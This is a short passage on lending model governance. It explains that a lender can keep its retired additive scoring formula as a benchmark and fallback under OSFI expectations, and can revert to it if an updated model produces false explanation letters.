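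Retesting is useful only if the lender can act on a bad result. OSFI expects firms to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, and the lender's old formula would serve well as both. If an update makes the letters false, the lender can go back to the old formula until the new version passes. The applicant can check the old formula's explanation because it is a sum.
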